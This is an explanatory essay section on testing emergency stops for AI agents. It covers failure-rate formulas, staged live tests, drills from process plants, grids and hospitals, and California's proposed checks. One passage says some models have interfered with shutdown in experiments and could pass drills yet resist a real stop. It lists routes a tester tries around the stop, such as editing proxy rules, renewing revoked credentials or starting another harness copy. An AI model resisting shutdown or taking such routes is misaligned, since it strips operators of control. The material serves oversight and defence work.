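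Some drills should begin with an alarm rather than an order to stop, so that they include the time people take to notice the problem and decide. OpenAI's 35-second halt, for instance, is timed only from the decision. Such a drill also shows whether people know who is supposed to decide. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, and found a power to pause, restrict or reroute AI systems but no one named to use it. A company may have named someone internally, and a drill would show whether that person can be reached.

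The drill uses 300 attempts for the same reason as the test before a restart, to catch a rare fault. If all the attempts use the same route, they test only that route, so the utility should divide them among all the ways the agent might pay, including emailing a request to the accounts department.

The time to restore matters too, because an operator who knows that payments can be back within half an hour has less reason to delay a stop.

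### How often to test

Safety engineers choose the interval between tests by estimating how long a hidden fault would last. Suppose a switch fails unnoticed at a rate of r times a year, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the switch almost certainly works. After t years, the chance that it has failed is about rt, which grows to rT by the next test. The average chance that it fails when someone needs it is therefore about

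rT ÷ 2.

With r = 0.1, or one failure in ten years, yearly tests give 5 percent. Monthly tests give 0.4 percent. The utility can also start from a target: to keep the chance below 1 percent, it would have to test every 0.2 years, or about every ten weeks. (The formula is an approximation that works when rT is small.)

Adding another switch helps too. The utility might be able to revoke the agent's credential at its own proxy and also have the bank block the agent's access. If the two switches fail independently and staff test both on the same day, the average chance that neither works is

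(rT)² ÷ 3,

or about 0.3 percent with yearly tests. This is slightly more than 5 percent of 5 percent, because both switches are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

Real switches are rarely independent. Suppose staff operate both through the same login service, and a tenth of each switch's failures are faults that disable both. If β is that fraction, the average chance that the stop fails becomes

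((1 − β)rT)² ÷ 3 + βrT ÷ 2.

With yearly tests, the total is about 0.8 percent. Separate failures contribute 0.27 percent, and shared failures contribute 0.5 percent even though they are only a tenth of all failures.

| Arrangement, with r = 0.1 | Average chance that the stop fails |
|---|---|
| One switch, tested yearly | 5% |
| One switch, tested monthly | 0.4% |
| Two independent switches, tested yearly | 0.3% |
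| Two switches with a tenth of failures shared, tested yearly | 0.8% |
| The same two, each tested yearly but six months apart | 0.4% |
| The same two, both tested monthly | 0.04% |

Testing one switch monthly is better than testing two partly dependent switches yearly, and probably cheaper. If the utility already has two, it can nearly halve the risk by testing them six months apart, because a shared fault then lasts at most half a year. This works only if staff who find one switch broken check the other immediately.

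The formula's weak point is the estimate of r. A plant that has used the same kind of valve for decades can count past failures, but few operators have such a record for an AI stop. If staff have seen no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that r is below 3 divided by the number of switch-years they have observed. To show that r is below 0.1, the utility would therefore need 30 switch-years without a failure, or three years with ten similar switches. Until then, it should test more often than the formula indicates.

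### Faults that are not random

The formula assumes that faults occur at random, as they roughly do when a valve corrodes. But a software switch usually breaks because someone changed something, such as the harness, the proxy or the bank's interface. If the utility tests the stop on the first of each month and makes such a change on the second, a faulty change can leave the stop broken for four weeks. A short test after every change would find the fault the same day.

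Testing the switches can also miss that they are no longer independent. Carlucci and colleagues describe how routine practice can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. Suppose a technician moves the bank's block onto the same login service as the proxy to avoid keeping a separate password. Both switches still pass every test, but a fault in that service now disables both. The utility would notice only by tracing the switches' dependencies again.

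A capable model poses a different problem because it may interfere with attempts to shut it down, as some models have in experiments. Drills cannot give a reliable failure rate for such a model, because it could allow a hundred of them and interfere only with a real stop. As Perez concludes, the stop must depend on controls that the model cannot alter, disable or get around.

The utility can test the stop without relying on the model's good behavior. It gives a security tester exactly the same access as the purchasing agent and asks the tester to keep paying suppliers after the stop. The tester might try to edit the proxy's rules, renew the revoked credential, start another copy of the harness or persuade a clerk to pay. The stop is inadequate if any attempt succeeds. Even if they all fail, a model may still find a route that the tester missed.

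*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, says that questions remain about how to isolate compromised components while keeping critical functions running. It also says that verifying emergency responses against human error and increasingly capable AI is a significant challenge. An operator should therefore be wary of any vendor that quotes a precise failure rate for a stop against a hostile model. The figures in the table cover only ordinary faults in the switches.

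### Drills in other industries

Process plants use proof tests to look for hidden faults in their safety systems. In a typical test, a technician feeds a false high-pressure reading into the system and checks that the shutdown valve closes. Fully closing the valve would interrupt production, so many plants do this only during planned maintenance. In between, they run partial-stroke tests, which move the valve slightly and then back. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would seal when fully closed.

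An AI stop can have a similar partial test. Every month, the utility could revoke the credential of a dummy agent that uses the same proxy, and once a year it could stop the real one. Suppose the monthly test detects 80 percent of faults and the yearly test detects the rest. With r = 0.1, the average chance of failure is then

0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.3%,

compared with 5 percent for the yearly test alone.

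Grid operators can't black out a city to practice restoring its power. After a total blackout, they rebuild the grid from a few power plants that can start without outside electricity. North American reliability standards require a live test of each of these plants at least once every three years. Regional coordinators must also hold two restoration drills a year, which can be simulations. The live tests show that each plant starts, and the simulations let operators in different companies practice the restoration together. But a simulation can include only the connections its designers knew about, and a drill on a copy of the utility's AI system would have the same limit.

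Hospitals hold downtime drills, in which staff work as if the electronic records were unavailable. Nurses write medication orders on paper, find patients' allergies in a printed or offline copy, and later enter everything into the computer. That last step is easy to leave out of a drill, but if nobody enters a dose, someone may give it again. Hospitals in the United States also run their emergency generators under load every month. A hospital could combine these practices by switching off its triage AI for an hour each month and measuring how long the nurses take to reach a normal pace without it.

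California may add the independent checks considered in the governor's September order. According to CalMatters, the recommendations that followed in November would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a further requirement for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.

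A tester has difficulty staying independent if the developer chooses and pays it. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous, of the AI evaluator METR, as saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The recommendations would let the state revoke the licenses of auditors that lose their independence, and suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations themselves. Both measures seem sensible. The tests should also cover partial stops and include some customers.

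### Testing without causing an outage

Tests on a live system find faults that tests on a copy would not, but they can also cause the interruption they are meant to prepare for. On October 4, 2021, Facebook engineers ran a command to check the spare capacity of the network linking the company's data centers, and it disconnected all the data centers. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours, partly because the failure also disabled the tools engineers would normally have used to repair it.

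The utility can limit this risk by testing in stages, and moving on only when the previous stage has passed:

1. Staff run the whole drill on a copy of the system with a simulated bank.
2. On the live system, the proxy records which requests it would have blocked but lets them through. This reveals a stop that would hit the wrong function.
3. Staff stop live payments to one supplier for ten minutes, on a quiet morning when no invoice is due.
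4. Staff stop all live payments for an hour, with the accounts department ready to take over.

For a function that controls equipment, staff should also decide in advance when to abandon the test. They might stop the pump scheduler only when the tanks are nearly full, and switch it back on if any tank falls below 60 percent. The command that restarts the function must not depend on anything the test switches off.

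A test can also leave the stop switch disabled. In process plants, technicians often bypass a protection while they test it, and someone may forget to remove the bypass. If one test in 100 leaves the switch disabled until the next test, the average chance that it fails when needed can't fall below about 1 percent, however often staff test it. A colleague should therefore check after each test that the switch is ready for use.

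The utility can weigh these risks against the benefit of frequent tests. Let c be the cost of one test, including the average cost of any outage it causes. Let w be how many times a year the utility needs the stop, and H the harm if it fails. The yearly cost of testing and of failed stops is c/T + wrTH/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (wrH)).

Suppose a test takes $500 of staff time and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 outage, so c is $1,000. Suppose also that the utility needs the stop once every two years, that r is 0.1, and that a failed stop costs $500,000. The best interval is then about 0.28 years, or a little over three months. If testing in stages cut c to $250, the best interval would fall by half, to about seven weeks, and the total yearly cost would also fall by half.
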